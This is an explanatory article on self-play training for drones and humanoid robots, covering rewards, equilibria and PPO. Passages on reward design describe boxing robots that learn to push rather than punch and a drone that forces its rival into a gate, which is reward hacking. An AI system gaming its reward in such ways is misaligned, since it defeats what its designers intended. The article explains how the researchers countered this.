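# Self-play and autocurricula for control agents: training two policies against each other, testing the result and using it on physical machines

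## What self-play and autocurricula are

Self-play trains a computer program by having it compete with itself. The opponent may be the current version of the program, an earlier version, or a twin that learns alongside it. The developers supply the rules of the contest and a scoring scheme, but no examples of good play. Researchers developed the method on board games and have since applied it to physical machines, including racing drones, small-scale cars and football-playing robots. An *autocurriculum* is the sequence of new problems that such training can generate, because when one competitor improves, the other has something new to learn.

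### Two drones on one track

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two simulated quadrotors to race each other through a course of gates. If the first drone learns to take a corner more tightly, the second may fly the same lap as before but reach the next gate behind instead of ahead, and so earn fewer points. Training then pushes the second drone to change how it flies, perhaps by taking a faster line or one that blocks its rival, and the first drone has to adapt in turn. When Pasumarti and colleagues plotted the points each drone collected during training, the lead alternated between the two. A drone trained alone, on a reward for progress along the track, produced a smooth curve with very little variation between runs.

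A *policy* is the learned function that turns what an agent observes into an action. In this race it is a neural network whose input is 42 numbers giving the drone's own velocity and orientation, the corners of the next two gates, and the position and velocity of the other drone. Its output is four numbers, a thrust and three rates of rotation. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect as much *reward* as possible. The reward is a number that the simulator computes at every time step. Here a drone earns 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind and 50 for completing a lap first, and it loses points for abrupt turning commands and for crashing. The *return* is the weighted sum of these rewards over a race. A reward t steps away has the weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.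 If γ is 0.99, a point 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point now.

The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A *Markov game* extends this model to several agents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it by the agents, the possible states, the actions open to each agent, the probability of each next state given all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. In the general form, each agent observes only part of the state. The most important feature for self-play is that the next state depends on every agent's action. For example, where one drone will be in half a second depends partly on whether the other swerves into its path.

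If the first drone flies policy π₁ and the second flies π₂, the first drone's objective is its expected discounted reward:

J₁(π₁, π₂) = E[ r₁(0) + γ r₁(1) + γ² r₁(2) + … + γᵀ r₁(T) ]

Here r₁(t) is the first drone's reward at step t, T is the last step, and E is the average over all the races these two policies might produce. The second drone's objective, J₂(π₁, π₂), adds up that drone's rewards over the same races.

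J₁ depends on both policies, but the first drone's training can change only π₁. While π₂ is frozen, the other drone is effectively a moving part of the track, so J₁ is an ordinary function of π₁ and training can aim for its maximum. Once the second drone learns too, each of its updates changes that function and may move the maximum. A change to π₁ that raised the score against an earlier version of the opponent can then lower it against a later one. Zhang and colleagues describe the environment as non-stationary from each agent's point of view. The first drone's best policy is therefore defined only for a specified opponent.

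### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

Game theory supplies the terms for specifying it. The *best response* to π₂ is the policy π₁ that makes J₁(π₁, π₂) as large as possible while π₂ stays fixed. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies, π₁\* and π₂\*, each of which is a best response to the other, so that neither side gains by changing its own policy alone:

J₁(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ J₁(π₁, π₂\*) for every π₁, and J₂(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ J₂(π₁\*, π₂) for every π₂

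Two learners that reached a Nash equilibrium would have no reason to change their policies. Zhang and colleagues note that computing one is generally intractable in complex games, and a common weaker goal is an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching policies.

A game is *zero-sum* if one side's gain always equals the other's loss, as in chess or rock-paper-scissors. Any other game is *general-sum*. The drone race is general-sum, because the trailing drone still earns 5 points at each gate and a crash that takes out both drones leaves both worse off. Two agents in a general-sum game can therefore share an interest in avoiding some outcomes even while they compete.

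*Exploitability* measures how much a best-responding opponent can win against a policy beyond the value of the game, where the value v is the average score that the first player can guarantee itself with perfect play. For a two-player zero-sum game:

Exploitability(π₁) = v − (the lowest J₁(π₁, π₂) that any opponent π₂ can force)

In rock-paper-scissors, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, v is 0. A player who always shows rock loses every round to paper, so that player's exploitability is 1. A player who shows rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, also does worst against paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. Only an even mixture of all three has an exploitability of 0. A player who always shows rock can still win every round in training if every partner happens to show scissors, so a high win rate against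 familiar opponents is weak evidence of a sound policy.

The measure is less useful outside two-player zero-sum games. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of poker, where equilibrium strategies no longer guaranteed bounded exploitability when the game went from two players to six. A four-drone race is even further from the two-player zero-sum case because the competitors also share an interest in avoiding crashes.

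### Why an opponent can keep supplying problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses a one-player version of Go to explain why a learner might need another player. The single player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to run stones along the edge of the board, and once the learner has found it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, white's stones and territories block black's expansion. The result is Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

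The environment limits how much a lone player can learn, so the only way to raise that limit is to supply more environments. Building them is slow work that resembles video-game design. Leibo and colleagues call the shortage of environments the "problem problem", and they propose making the learners each other's environment. A player has to choose a strategy and also learn to carry it out as a long chain of elementary actions. Once it does both well enough to beat its opponent, the opponent's old strategy stops working and the opponent changes it. The first player then has to adapt, which means learning another chain of actions.

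A reinforcement learner normally has to divide its effort between doing what already works and trying something else. In a contest, a learner that always follows its current best estimate still ends up in unfamiliar situations, because its opponent keeps changing what works. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation" and think it can move a learner out of a mediocre solution where it would otherwise have stayed indefinitely.

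Cooperation creates new problems in a different way. People who share a pasture do best as a group if everyone holds back, but each of them gains by grazing more. A rule with penalties may fix that, but enforcing it takes effort and everyone would prefer that others did it, which is a second dilemma. If the group hires watchmen, it then needs someone to supervise them. The evidence for this half of the argument comes mostly from biology and studies of human institutions, with only hints from simulated agents.

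Leibo and colleagues hypothesize only that this sometimes happens, and they give rock-paper-scissors as a counterexample. A population that mostly plays rock gives way to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors to rock. The same challenges repeat forever and no player gets better. Game theorists call such a game non-transitive because one strategy can beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third. In a transitive game the strategies form a ranking, so beating the current champion is real progress.

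Forgetting can make training cycle back to old tactics even when the game allows progress. If the newest version of a policy has lost the skill that beat a much older one, the old tactic works again. Successful self-play systems therefore train against many varied past versions (fictitious self-play), and some add opponents trained in other ways (a league). Not all forgetting is harmful, though. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, rediscovered several of the corner sequences that human experts use and later dropped some of them for other variations.

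Leibo and colleagues expect self-play in games with few possible strategies to settle towards a Nash equilibrium. They observe that in very large games, such as Go and chess, self-play does seem to keep producing new ideas, and simulated hide-and-seek has since added another example. This is a generalization from a handful of games, so an engineer cannot use it to predict what will happen in a given drone race. The alternating reward curves don't show whether the drones are making progress, because two drones that kept cycling through the same strategies would produce similar curves. Measuring progress requires testing against opponents from outside the pair. In simulated races against policies from three other training methods, the competitively trained drone won 91% on average, which suggests that the two drones had not only been cycling.

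### Neighbouring methods

Other training methods also vary what the learner faces and are easily confused with self-play. In a hand-made curriculum, a researcher orders the tasks, for example an empty track, then narrower gates, then obstacles. The researcher must judge which tasks are harder and when to move on, and the sequence ends when the researcher stops adding to it. Self-play needs no such schedule because the opponent is roughly as strong as the learner, so the game is neither hopeless nor trivial.

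Training against a fixed opponent turns the Markov game back into a single-agent problem. The learner may find a best response, and it is then in the position of the lone Go player. Its policy may also be good only against that opponent. Something similar can happen when the opponents learn too, if they are always the same ones. Geles and colleagues trained four drones together and found that they avoided each other almost perfectly, because they had settled on complementary racing lines. When each policy raced copies of itself instead, the share of the race that the drones completed fell to about 60%.

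Domain randomization varies quantities such as mass, friction and delay in the simulator so that the policy tolerates errors in the model. The designer chooses the distribution of these variations beforehand, regardless of how the policy flies. A random gust exposes a weakness in the policy only by chance, whereas an opponent that learns earns reward for finding one. Pasumarti and colleagues used the same randomization for their solo and competing drones, so randomization cannot explain the differences between them. Their cleanest comparison is with a drone that had the same win-oriented reward but no rival in training. On the harder of two tracks, with obstacles, that drone completed none of its 50 three-lap runs, while the drone that had trained against a rival coped with obstacles.

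A designer can use these methods together. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) treats the choice of environments and the choice of co-players as separate decisions. Its baselines pair each of two ways of picking environments (domain randomization, and a method that replays selected earlier ones) with each of three kinds of self-play. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) ranks traffic scenes by their usefulness for training to choose which to run next, and a self-play policy drives the cars in them. The ranking is a curriculum in the ordinary sense, and self-play provides only the behaviour of the other cars, which changes as the shared policy learns.

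### From board games to machines

Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn in eight to ten hours of machine time to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. In one of his procedures, the program acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its scoring formula after every move, while Beta kept its own for a whole game and adopted Alpha's whenever Alpha came out ahead. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a neural network that learned backgammon by choosing the moves for both sides, starting with random play. A later version, with hand-designed input features and a short look-ahead, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Tesauro attributed part of this success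 to the dice, which forced the network into varied positions. He warned that in a game without chance, self-play might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Sims (1994), in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, applied competition to virtual creatures in simulated physics, whose bodies and control systems evolved together as they fought over a cube. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, used search to improve on its current policy and then learned from the resulting games. Its sacrifices for positional advantage surprised human players and have influenced professional chess.

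Tesauro also saw why robots would be harder, and his reasons still apply. A backgammon program has about 20 legal moves for a typical roll, so it can score them all and choose the best. The drone policy of Pasumarti and colleagues can't score every option because it sets four continuous quantities, fifty times a second in the simulator. It also has to learn to stay in the air while it learns to race.

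Simulation is also exact for backgammon but only approximate for drones. On the simpler track, the average speed of the competitively trained drone differed by 0.43 metres per second between simulator and reality, and that of the solo drone with the progress reward differed by 0.76. Opponents add physical effects, such as the downwash from their rotors, which Geles and colleagues had to model separately. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023) notes that motion blur and a camera's narrow field of view make it hard even to see the opponent. Both racing experiments tracked the drones with a motion-capture system instead, so neither shows how a policy would perform if it had to find its opponent with its own camera.

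The drones of Geles and colleagues race at up to 22 metres per second, and a collision can destroy them, so the trial and error that is harmless in a board game has to take place in simulation. A policy may then first meet unfamiliar behaviour on the real machine. Pasumarti and colleagues raced their policy on real drones against one from a different training method, which had transferred badly and lost to every other opponent. All three races ended as draws because the better policy crashed every time, twice when it was clearly ahead. It crashed because the weaker drone behaved unlike anything it had met in training.

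The opponent may also be a person. Geles and colleagues raced their drones, which had trained only against artificial pilots, against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. He finished all ten of his solo trials, but in five one-on-one races he completed 53% of the distance on average. The policy finished all five races, and the two aircraft touched once in mid-air. The researchers think he completed less of the distance because he took greater risks as he fell behind. Five races are too few to show how the policy would perform against other pilots, especially one who kept level with it.

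## Designing the contest: rewards, roles and actions

Before training starts, the designer of a self-play contest decides whether the two sides have the same task, what earns points, what each agent observes of the other and which movements it controls. Training then finds policies that score well under those rules, including some the designer would not have wanted. The drone race of Pasumarti and colleagues involves most of these choices. Pursuit requires others because the two sides have different tasks, and boxing does because the machine falls over so easily.

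### Equal and unequal roles

In a race, both sides have the same task. Pasumarti and colleagues gave their two drones identical bodies, observations and rewards, but each had its own policy and learned from its own experience. After training, they kept the policy that had collected more reward. Equal roles let a policy race copies of itself and make results easy to interpret, because two equally good policies should win equally often.

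In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained one quadrotor to catch another in an arena of 3.6 by 4.8 metres. The two aircraft are identical, so neither is more agile, but their rewards differ because their tasks do. The pursuer earns up to 10 points for coming within 10 centimetres of the evader, plus a small bonus for closing the distance. The evader earns 0.025 points for every time step and loses 10 if the pursuer catches it. At 50 steps a second, an evader that stays free until the 10-second limit earns 12.5 points.

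Rewards like these must be designed to avoid encouraging unwanted ways of scoring. An aircraft that leaves the arena loses 10 points, but its opponent gains nothing. If the pursuer earned points when the evader left, it might learn to drive the evader across the boundary instead of catching it, and the boundary is there only because the real room has walls. An exit also ends the episode early, so the training algorithm adds an estimate of the points the other aircraft could still have earned.

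Speed of contact was another problem. A head-on interception at full speed would count as a capture and could wreck both aircraft. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues therefore reduced the capture bonus when the closing speed v exceeds 1.5 metres per second:

capture bonus = 10 × exp(−3 × (v − 1.5))

At a closing speed of 2 metres per second the bonus is 2.2 points, and at 2.5 it is 0.5. In 24 recorded captures on real aircraft, the median closing speed was 0.73 metres per second and the highest was 1.68. For these flights, the researchers widened the capture distance from 10 centimetres to 15. The simulated aircraft could pass through each other, but real propeller guards can touch before the aircraft's centres are within 10 centimetres of each other.

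A single win rate can mislead when the roles are unequal, because a method may produce a strong pursuer and a weak evader. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues score each method by the lower of its win rates in the two roles. *AgilePE* (2026) describes another pursuit-evasion system, in which policies learned both roles by self-play and then flew real drones.

### Zero-sum and general-sum rewards

A designer can make any two-player contest zero-sum by rewarding each side with its own score minus the opponent's. In the drone race, where a drone loses 2 points for crashing, the penalties would then cancel if both drones crashed together, and a drone would gain 2 points by making its rival crash. Pasumarti and colleagues kept the scores separate, so a drone that crashes loses 2 points whatever happens to the other.

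Even with separate scores, a drone that causes a crash may receive no penalty. In one real race, a drone with a slight lead flew a wide line into a gate, forcing its rival to the outside, and the rival hit the gate frame. The reward has no term for blocking, but the manoeuvre raises the leader's score because passing a gate in the lead earns 10 points instead of 5 and finishing the lap first earns another 50. A designer who wants to discourage such blocks could penalise the blocking drone for some of the damage, but the simulator would then need a rule for deciding which drone was at fault.

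In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026) model boxing between two humanoid robots as a zero-sum game and argue on that basis that their training approaches a Nash equilibrium. However, the rewards they list are not zero-sum. A robot earns 50 points for landing a clean punch and loses 8 for receiving one, so if each robot lands one, both gain 42 points on these two terms. Both can also earn points at the same time for facing and approaching each other. These extra terms help the robots learn, but they mean that the equilibrium argument covers a simpler game than the one used in training.

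A training reward can also give little weight to the event that decides a win. In the January version of *RoboStriker*, a robot earns only 0.3 points when its opponent falls, although a fall decides the bout when the researchers count wins.

### Dense and sparse rewards

A *dense* reward gives feedback at almost every time step, while a *sparse* reward pays only when particular events happen. Most earlier work on drone racing used a dense reward for progress towards the next gate:

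progress reward = (distance to the gate one step ago) − (distance to the gate now)

Pasumarti and colleagues removed this term. Their drones earn points only at gates and at the end of a lap. On a track with six gates, a drone earns 110 points per lap if it leads throughout and 30 if it trails throughout. It loses 2 points for a crash that ends its race, 0.1 for each time step in contact with something, and an amount that depends on how fast its turning commands are. The printed formula for this last deduction has an extra minus sign, which would make it a bonus, but the researchers describe it as a way of minimizing energy, so it must be a penalty. The overall reward is less sparse than a single prize for winning, since a fast drone reaches a gate about once a second.

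To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of having a rival, they trained four kinds of policy: dense or sparse reward, each with one drone or two. The two-drone dense version added a reward for gaining ground on the other drone. They used two tracks, a figure-of-eight (the lemniscate track) and a harder one with a dive through two gates, each with and without obstacles. The obstacles forced a drone to fly away from the next gate before it could reach it. The policies trained alone first flew alone, making 50 attempts at three laps on each track:

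| Track | Dense reward: average speed | Dense reward: attempts completed | Sparse reward: average speed | Sparse reward: attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemniscate | 4.07 m/s | 100% | 3.57 m/s | 100% |
| Lemniscate with obstacles | no lap completed | 0% | 3.95 m/s | 98% |
| Complex | 5.01 m/s | 98% | 4.30 m/s | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | no lap completed | 0% | 4.58 m/s | 0% |

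On clear tracks the dense reward produced faster drones, but with obstacles it failed completely. Pasumarti and colleagues blame the progress term. Suppose a drone is 3 metres from a gate and has to back off to 4 metres to get round an obstacle. It loses 1 point backing off and earns 4 flying to the gate, for a total of 3, the same as for a straight flight. Once the drone has mastered the detour, it therefore loses almost nothing by taking it, apart from the discount on later rewards. But the loss comes first, and a drone that tries only the first half of the detour scores worse than one that doesn't try, so training can easily get stuck before the drone learns the whole manoeuvre.

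Every kind of policy raced every other in simulation, with 50 races per pairing on each version of the tracks. The policy trained with a sparse reward and a rival won 91.17% of its races on average. Against the solo policy with the dense reward, it won all 50 races on the clear lemniscate track and 42 of 50 on the clear complex track. Its lowest win rates were 62% against the solo sparse policy and 66% against the dense policy trained with a rival, both on the lemniscate track, often because the opponent flew into it or behaved erratically. Adding a rival didn't help the dense policy, which often lost more races than its solo version and still failed with obstacles, perhaps because its two dense reward terms were hard to balance.

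In this experiment, a rival helped when the reward left the drone free to choose its route. The rival also gave the drone a reason to hurry, because passing a gate second is worth half as much. Dense rewards can still work for racing, and Geles and colleagues used one for their four-drone races. Their drones earn 1 point for each metre of progress and a small bonus for rank. At 50 steps a second, this bonus gives the leader less than 0.4 points per second more than the last drone, while progress at racing speed is worth about 14. Competition therefore changes the reward only slightly, and the drones mostly learn to fly the course fast. Their track had seven gates and no added obstacles, and the dense reward also worked for Pasumarti and colleagues when there were no added obstacles. Geles and colleagues also made the early stages of training easier, with gates of twice the normal size and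 opponents that the learner could neither observe nor hit.

Dense terms can also lead to *reward hacking*, collecting reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Yin and colleagues warn that if a boxing robot earns points for any contact, it tends to push, lean or bump into its opponent instead of punching. They therefore reward a hit only if the fist touches something, the opponent's torso registers a force and the fist is moving towards the opponent faster than the robot's own torso. The last condition rules out contact made by walking into the opponent with arms out. They also reward bringing a fist close to the opponent only while that fist is moving towards it, so a robot can't collect points by standing nearby.

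The results on real drones agree with those from the simulated races but rest on much less evidence. The policy trained with the sparse reward and a rival had a smaller speed gap between simulation and reality than the solo dense policy (0.43 against 0.76 metres per second). It also crashed less often, although neither had crashed in simulation, and it was the only policy to complete the lemniscate track with obstacles in the real world. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that the rival acts as a tougher form of domain randomization, but they did not test this. The comparison changes both the reward and the number of drones, so it is unclear which change helped. A rival alone is evidently not enough, because the two-drone dense policy transferred so badly that it became the weakest of the four.

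Each pairing had only three real races. On the clear complex track, the policy trained against a rival with a sparse reward won two races against the policy trained alone with a dense reward, and the third was a draw after a collision. Ignoring draws, a drone evenly matched with its opponent would win at least two of three races half the time. The 91.17% figure comes entirely from simulation, and there were too few real races to confirm it.

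### How the reward sets the accepted risk

The points also determine how dangerous a manoeuvre can be and still pay. Consider a drone that is in second place as it approaches the last gate of the last lap. If it stays behind, it earns 5 points. If it overtakes, it earns 10 for the gate and 50 for the lap, or 60 in total. If it crashes, it loses 2. Suppose that an attempt to overtake either succeeds, with probability p, or ends in a crash. Overtaking then pays on average if:

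60p − 2(1 − p) > 5, which means p > 7/62, or about 11%

A drone that follows this reward should attempt the pass even if it expects to crash almost nine times out of ten. With a crash penalty of 100, the condition becomes:

60p − 100(1 − p) > 5, which means p > 105/160, or about 66%

In general, if overtaking earns w points, staying behind earns s and a crash loses c, the threshold is (s + c)/(w + c). A designer can raise it without changing the crash penalty. For example, removing the 50-point lap bonus would reduce the reward for overtaking to 10 points and raise the threshold to 7/12, or 58%.

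The calculation is simplified and ignores the penalty for turning and the discount on later rewards. Many failed attempts also leave a drone safely in second place, which makes overtaking worthwhile at even lower odds of success. With the original crash penalty, one success offsets almost eight crashes, while with a penalty of 100 it takes nearly two successes to offset one crash. Earlier in the race, a crash also forfeits the points from all the remaining gates.

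The reward sets the accepted risk, whether or not the designer had a level of risk in mind. A crash penalty of 2 is less than half the reward for passing one gate in second place. That may be reasonable in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but the owner of a real drone would probably choose a larger penalty. Anyone who judges such a policy should therefore ask for the reward and calculate the accepted risk from it. An enormous penalty, however, may teach the drone to stay away from gates and rivals altogether, because it crashes constantly early in training.

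The flights of Pasumarti and colleagues fit this account. On the complex track, their drone averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent and passed the final gate at 8.3. Once the opponent had crashed, it averaged 5.3 and passed the final gate at 5.4. The drone was then certain to earn the points for leading as long as it kept flying, so there was less reason to take risks.

Geles and colleagues tested how penalties for flying too close affect risk-taking in drone racing. Each drone receives a penalty when another is less than 20 centimetres away. The penalty is tiny at first and rises steeply to more than 1 point per time step at 10 centimetres, which counts as a collision. Both this penalty and the one for the collision itself grow with speed, and the team varied the coefficient that controls how much. Raising it made flight slower but safer. At the value they chose, four copies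 of the policy completed over 89% of the race distance on average.

The best setting depends on how the race is scored. In the 64,000 four-drone races that Geles and colleagues simulated, policies trained alone for pure speed won the most races but also crashed the most. The researchers accept that such a policy may be the better choice if only winning counts, but their own policy does better if finishing also matters.

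### What each agent observes of the other

Pasumarti and colleagues give each drone its rival's position and velocity, but not the rival's orientation, which would show a turn slightly earlier, or its upcoming commands. When Sánchez Roncero and colleagues hid the evader's velocity from the pursuer in simulation, the pursuer became slower and made fewer captures. In five real flights, the pursuer's course pointed more closely to where the evader would be 0.3 seconds later, if it flew straight on, than to its current position. This suggests that the pursuer aims ahead of its target, but doesn't prove that the network makes an explicit prediction.

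With more than one opponent, the format of the information matters too. Geles and colleagues first combine the data on all opponents in a network layer whose output doesn't depend on the number or order of opponents. When they replaced this layer with a plain list that left empty places for absent drones, the policy crashed into gates more often than into opponents. Poorly organized information about the other drones had made it worse at flying the course.

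An opponent can disrupt a policy that observes it. In the real races run by Pasumarti and colleagues, a weak drone flying the two-drone dense policy led their best policy to crash in all three races between them. The weak drone's unfamiliar movements entered the best policy's network at every time step. Because of these three draws, the best policy only matched the solo dense policy's average win rate in the real races on the lemniscate track, even though it beat that policy head to head.

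Withholding information about other drones is hardly a solution. Geles and colleagues also tested policies that couldn't observe other drones, and when four copies of one raced together, they all took the same line and collided at the first gate 85% of the time. It is probably better to vary both the opponents and the quality of the data during training. Geles and colleagues added measurement errors to the observations and sometimes removed an opponent from them.

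A designer can provide information in training that the policy won't have in flight. Pasumarti and colleagues trained each policy with a *critic*, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic receives both drones' observations and is needed only during training. The policy never receives the positions of the obstacles. On tracks with obstacles, it receives its own position in the room and learns from experience which places to avoid, so it would probably fly into an obstacle that someone had moved.

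### Which actions the policy controls

A policy can command a machine at different levels. It could set a drone's velocity and leave the tilting and balancing to a conventional controller, or it could set the thrust and rotation rates itself, as in the racing and pursuit experiments described here. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues chose thrust and rotation rates because an earlier benchmark had found that policies using these commands follow agile flight paths better. However, such a policy can also tip the drone over, so it has to learn to avoid doing so.

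This drawback is much greater for a humanoid robot. The Unitree G1, which Yin and colleagues used for boxing, has 29 joints to control, and most combinations of joint positions make it fall. Two untrained robots would both fall before either learned anything about boxing. Yin and colleagues therefore let the boxing policy choose only from movements that a separate network had already learned to perform. They built this set of movements in several steps.

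The researchers first recorded professional boxers with a motion-capture suit. The January version describes 46 clips, about 14 minutes in total, which they doubled by swapping left and right. They adapted the recordings to the robot's proportions and trained a policy in simulation to imitate them without falling. An encoder network then learned to compress each movement into a code of 32 numbers, and a decoder network learned to turn a code, together with the robot's current posture and motion, into targets for the 29 joints. Every code is scaled to length 1 so that the boxing policy can't choose extreme values that the decoder wasn't trained on.

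From then on the decoder stays fixed, and the boxing policy outputs codes instead of joint positions. It starts from the code typical of the robot's current posture and adds a correction. The only information it receives about the opponent is the directions and distances from its own fists to the opponent's torso, and from the opponent's fists to its own torso. It trains first against a stationary opponent. Then two boxers train against each other by a form of fictitious self-play. Throughout training, the robots receive a style reward for moving like the recorded boxers.

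Yin and colleagues tested *RoboStriker* in a simulated tournament in which a robot lost when any part of its body except its feet touched the ground. The revised version of the paper from August (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added an important opponent, a boxer that controls its joints directly but also receives the style reward. In bouts against a common opponent, *RoboStriker* had a landing rate of 68.5%, which is the share of attempted punches that made contact with a force of more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water.

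| Opponent | *RoboStriker*'s win rate | Opponent's landing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted movements, trained against random past opponents | 68.52% | 42.0% |
| Restricted movements, trained against the latest opponent only | 76.24% | 35.0% |
| Restricted movements, no style reward | 82.41% | 49.0% |
| Restricted movements, trained against a fixed opponent | 84.47% | 23.1% |
| Restricted movements, practice against a standing opponent only | 95.38% | 21.0% |
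| Restricted movements, no practice before self-play | 98.50% | 5.0% |
| Direct joint control with style reward | 92.50% | 28.5% |
| Direct joint control | 100.00% | 14.2% |

The January version describes a tournament with 20 bouts per pairing, while the August version describes 20 rounds of 4,096 bouts. All 28 win rates that appear in both versions are identical to two decimal places. The August description is more plausible because 20 bouts can only produce win rates that are multiples of 5%.

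The bottom row may be weaker evidence for restricting the movements than it looks, because a win in this tournament may require little boxing. The boxer that had no practice before self-play landed only 5% of its punches but still beat the boxer with direct joint control in 94% of bouts, presumably because its opponent mostly fell over on its own. The January version's measure of upright posture supports this. The score of the boxer with direct joint control corresponds to a constant lean of about 56 degrees, and *RoboStriker*'s to one of about 14. A fairer comparison is with the boxer that has both direct joint control and the style reward. *RoboStriker* won 92.5% of those bouts, so restricting the movements helped beyond the effect of the style reward.

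A larger set of movements helped only up to a point. With codes of only 8 or 16 numbers, the decoder reproduced the recorded movements poorly, and the resulting boxers won 7.1% and 23.6% of bouts against the standard version, which used 32. With 64 numbers, the decoder was slightly more accurate than with 32, but the boxer won 39.2% of bouts against the standard version. Yin and colleagues think the larger space slowed learning. If so, longer training might narrow the gap.

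The evidence from real robots is much weaker. Yin and colleagues put two G1 robots in a room with motion capture, which supplied their relative positions, and ran the policies on the robots' own processors. They report stable movements with physical contact and show pictures of them, but give no counts of bouts, wins, falls or landed punches. This shows that the method can run on hardware, but not how often the robots stay upright or whether the ranking from the simulator holds.

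A restriction can also rule out useful movements. *RoboStriker*'s policy can combine codes in new sequences, but it can only make movements that the decoder can produce, and the decoder learned from a short set of recordings of people. A robot might have a better way to brace itself or recover from a stumble that no boxer would use, and this training would not find it. The restriction also doesn't prevent all bad movements. Without the style reward, the boxer struck erratically and took up unnatural postures, although it used the same kind of decoder.

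Safety rules can restrict a contest in a similar way. In *Policy Gradient with Self-Attention for Model-Free Distributed Nonlinear Multi-Agent Games* (2025), two teams of three small wheeled robots played a pursuit game in an arena of 3.2 by 2 metres. A safety filter, a separate controller that overrides unsafe commands, kept them from colliding. One simulated game ended in deadlock because the filter blocked every robot from passing the others in a tight space. The policies were trained in a simpler simulator, and the filter in effect changed the rules of the game.

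The restriction in *RoboStriker* also means that its equilibrium argument applies, at best, to opponents that choose from the same movements. An opponent that controls its joints directly can make all of those movements and others, so the worst result it could force on *RoboStriker* is at least as bad and may be much worse. The tournament didn't test this, because its two boxers with direct joint control were too weak.

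## Running the training loop, and why it can go in circles

Once a designer has set the rules and rewards, self-play training repeats a short loop thousands of times. The learning algorithm in the loop is often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on single agents.

### One pass through the loop

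In the simplest version, one network plays both sides:

1. Copy the current policy into both seats.
2. Play many simulated games in parallel. The program stores every observation, action and reward, and the probability that the policy gave to each action it took.
3. Estimate the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better the game went after it than the critic had predicted.
4. Update the policy with PPO, so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The critic learns from the same data.
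5. At regular intervals, save a frozen copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*.
6. Go back to step 1 with the updated policy.

Geles and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 passes and had about 55 by the end of training. Many systems use an older checkpoint as the opponent. PPO can then learn only from the current policy's experience, because it needs data from the policy it is updating. Hugging Face's *Self-Play*, a course page on a training toolkit for the Unity game engine, lists settings for how often to save a checkpoint, how often to change the opponent, how many old versions to keep and how often to play against the latest one.

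Step 3 relies on the critic. If V(s) is its estimate of the reward still to come from state s, its error at step t is:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

Suppose the critic expects 40 more points. The drone then passes a gate in the lead, which earns 10, and the critic now expects 35. With γ = 0.99, the error is 10 + 34.65 − 40 = 4.65, so things went better than predicted. Since an action may pay off only later, the advantage also includes later errors, with shrinking weights:

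A(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. The higher it is, the more the calculation relies on the rewards that followed rather than on the critic's estimates, which vary less by chance. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, trained two agents to paint and lock tiles on a 10 by 10 grid, where the agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins. With λ = 0.95, the final version won 77.1% of its games against a player that moved at random, averaged over ten training runs. When Singh used the plain discounted sum of rewards instead, the agent won 9.6% in a single run.

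### PPO's clipped objective

A batch of games is reliable evidence only about policies similar to the one that played them. If an update moves the policy far away, the advantages no longer apply. PPO therefore chooses the new weights to maximise an objective that stops rewarding large changes:

L(θ) = E[ min( ρ(θ) A, clip(ρ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ]

- θ stands for the weights of the policy network.
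- E is the average over all the time steps in the batch.
- A is the estimated advantage of the action taken at a given step.
- ρ(θ) is the probability of that action under the new weights, divided by its probability under the weights that collected the data. It starts at 1. For continuous commands such as thrust, probability densities take the place of probabilities.
- clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any ratio outside this range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.
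- min takes the smaller of the two products.

Suppose an action had an advantage of 2. Raising its probability by 20% increases its term from 2 to 2.4, but raising it by 50% also gives 2.4, so the objective doesn't reward an increase beyond 20%. If the advantage was −2, making the action less likely stops improving the term once the probability ratio falls to 0.8. But if an update makes this bad action 50% more likely, the penalty isn't capped. The term is −3, because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped product, −2.4, and the unclipped product, −3.

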